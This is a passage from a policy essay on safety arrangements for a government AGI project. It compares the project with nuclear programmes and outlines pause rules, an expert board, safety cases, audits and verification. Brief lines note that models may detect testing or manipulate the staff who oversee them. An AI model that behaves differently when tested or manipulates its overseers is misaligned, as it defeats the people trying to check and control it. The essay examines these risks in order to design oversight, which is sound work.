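Naval Reactors had the most to lose from its own mistakes. A reactor accident would have killed sailors and might have led foreign ports to turn its ships away. The other organisations could seriously harm outsiders and still be able to do their work, and secrecy kept many of those outsiders from objecting.

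This can't be the whole explanation, because Soviet officers had crews to protect too. Naval Reactors also had a powerful director who understood the technology, stayed for decades and could insist on careful work. It relied mainly on one type of reactor and tested new designs on land. A frontier AI project would struggle to do the same if it released a new model to its staff every few months.

A state developer would therefore probably take more care to protect its own mission than to protect outsiders. Four examples can't prove this, especially since people remember these organisations for unusually good or bad results, but they are evidence against the idea that having no customers is enough to make a developer careful.

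### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. A president who orders a nuclear strike causes harm directly, while an AI company may release a model that other people later misuse. This objection matters less for a secret state-built model, which the public can't misuse unless somebody steals or leaks it.

A model is also easier to steal than uranium, because it fits on a portable drive, whereas a thief would need special equipment to move a tonne of uranium. The NSA's stolen software is therefore a better guide to the risk of theft than any reactor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that international inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but would find no physical trace in a data centre of what its chips had been computing.

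The nuclear comparison works better for chips. Belfield notes that each product a group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Governments might therefore find it easier to control who can train a frontier model than who can build a reactor, as long as training still requires huge numbers of advanced chips.

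Engineers also understand reactors better than they understand language models, which may detect when they are being tested. Naval Reactors' methods might therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI project.

### Reporting problems and stopping work

Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features are meant for a project that centralises AGI development under US government control. The first is a system for passing warnings upwards. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever the project's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

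Under the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed, OpenAI tested its models after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. OpenAI would then have to run about four rounds of tests a year, Anthropic two, and Google DeepMind one or two.

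To speed up urgent warnings about dangerous AI abilities, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting CRITIC, a system US intelligence agencies use to alert the president and other leaders to immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in delivering alerts from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal also includes regular drills.

Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel of experts from outside their chain of command, as NRC employees can. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Such a panel might have dealt with the AEC experts' doubts about emergency cooling years before the public hearings. An emergency system would have helped the NSA only if officials had been willing to tell Microsoft about the flaw.

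The second feature is a set of rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the project's board having the final say. The president could also order a halt.

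A short halt would be cheap. Suppose the project has 1,000 technical staff and each raises a false alarm an average of once a century. If each alarm stops 200,000 chips for an hour, at $2 per chip-hour, the project loses about $4 million a year. By comparison, the chips for a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $0.9 billion. A saboteur could abuse the power to stop work, but would need senior support to prolong the pause.

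Nuclear weapons sites can pause work without customers or public pressure, but a rule that lets people stop work helps only if their managers accept the delay. In 2013, the director of Los Alamos stopped most work in its plutonium building because of concerns about an accidental chain reaction, and some of the work didn't resume for years. At Rocky Flats, however, production continued after two serious fires.

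### A board that can refuse

The third feature is a civilian board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before training a model with much more compute than before or letting a model do certain kinds of research. The board could approve reversible decisions by simple majority, but riskier decisions would need a supermajority.

Before each major step, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before pre-training, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets new permissions. If the staff couldn't make a convincing case, the work would stop.

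The safety board for nuclear weapons plants is the closest model for the AI board's membership. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, but the AI project would have to obey the AI board, and Congress would need to grant this authority by law. A president who could dismiss the AI board's members might still get the decisions he wanted, so the law would also have to limit the president's power to dismiss them as far as the Constitution allows.

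Finding qualified board members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The board could recruit from CAISI or from independent groups such as METR, but these organizations have few staff, and the project would want to hire many of the same people.

The safety cases would be harder still. The NRC expects a reactor design to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe core accident each year. Even 7,000 reactor-years without an accident show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 1 in 2,300, by the same calculation as for rare misbehaviour in AI tests. Reactor engineers support the rest of their argument with well-understood physics and data on how often each part fails, but AI developers have no equivalent. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write an adequate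 safety case for a very advanced model before the project is ready to train it, and that long pauses are therefore likely. A government that started the project to win a race would be tempted to lower the standard instead of pausing.

### Auditors and risk estimates

For the fourth feature, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two separate teams. Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The auditors might belong to a special inspector general's office, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, but wouldn't decide whether to continue.

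This separation addresses a weakness of the AEC, which commissioned a study of reactor accidents and then had a reason to withhold the result. The team should also estimate the total risk, because leaders might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of four checkpoints without noticing that this adds up to nearly 4%.

But experts disagree widely about how likely AI catastrophes are, so the team's estimates could be badly wrong. The estimates would still give the board and Congress something to question. If the estimate fell from 5% to 1% shortly before a deadline, the team would have to explain what had changed.

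### Rivals, treaties and automated research

The fifth feature is a geopolitics division to follow other countries' progress and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse lists five possible crises: a US pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of a model, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. The division would be separate from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to get more money or to skip a safety test.

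The sixth is a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements on AI. If the US and China both wanted to slow down, each would need to know that the other had done so. Special chips could require a licence to run or limit how many other chips they connect to. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing the project at a national laboratory like Sandia, which already works on remote sensing for verification. The team wouldn't need access to the secret model and could cooperate with other countries. The US and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way in 1988, when they tested methods for measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions.

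None of the four organisations failed because it lacked such a division or verification project. These features address the danger of a race, which the Manhattan Project illustrates better. They might also make a pause more likely, because leaders have less reason to continue if they know that a rival has stopped.

The seventh feature is a plan for automated research. The nuclear programmes offer little guidance here, because their reactors couldn't design new reactors. The board would set limits on what AI systems may decide and how much they may speed up the work. If AI systems made research 30 times as fast, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing, so a team that now spends 100 hours a week on reviews would need 3,000 hours, or about 75 full-time reviewers. The plan would also reserve some of the automated researchers' time for safety work.

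### The Super Intelligence Force and other current bodies

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads it, with three vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its other members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

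*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents. The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, so it should finish in February 2027.

The table matches the seven features with past failures and the closest current US arrangements. The matches are inferences from what these bodies have made public.

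| Safety feature | Past failure it addresses | Closest current counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of information | AEC experts' doubts about cooling systems | CRITIC, dissent procedures at some agencies, and the Force's request for incident reports |
| Pause protocols | Continued work at unsafe weapons plants | None specific to AI |
| Board with binding authority | Weapons plants judging their own safety | The 1988 safety board, which covers only nuclear sites and can't give orders |
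| Audit and risk monitoring | The AEC's unpublished accident study | Inspectors general and CAISI, but no known team that estimates catastrophic AI risk |
| Geopolitics division | The Manhattan Project's overestimate of its rivals | Intelligence agencies and the Force |
| Verification | None of the four precedents | Sandia's verification research, which isn't specific to AI |
| Plan for automated research | None of the four precedents | Only a general rule that national security AI must be controllable |

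The Force's incident reports could become a useful warning system, but the request for them concerns companies. Public descriptions of the Force include no power to stop a company's or a government laboratory's training run. Its members all work for the president or advise him, so it couldn't act as an independent board.

Clayton's position makes the Force a weak substitute for a geopolitics division too. He oversees the agencies that judge China's progress, but he leads a group whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead. If those agencies found that China was further behind than expected, the finding would weaken his argument against slowing down.

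Under its charter, the Force is to plan for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation". It is also tasked with keeping America ahead, so its role resembles the AEC's combination of promotion and regulation. The resemblance is limited for now because the Force coordinates policy and doesn't build or license models. It would be much closer if the president also put the Force in charge of a state project.
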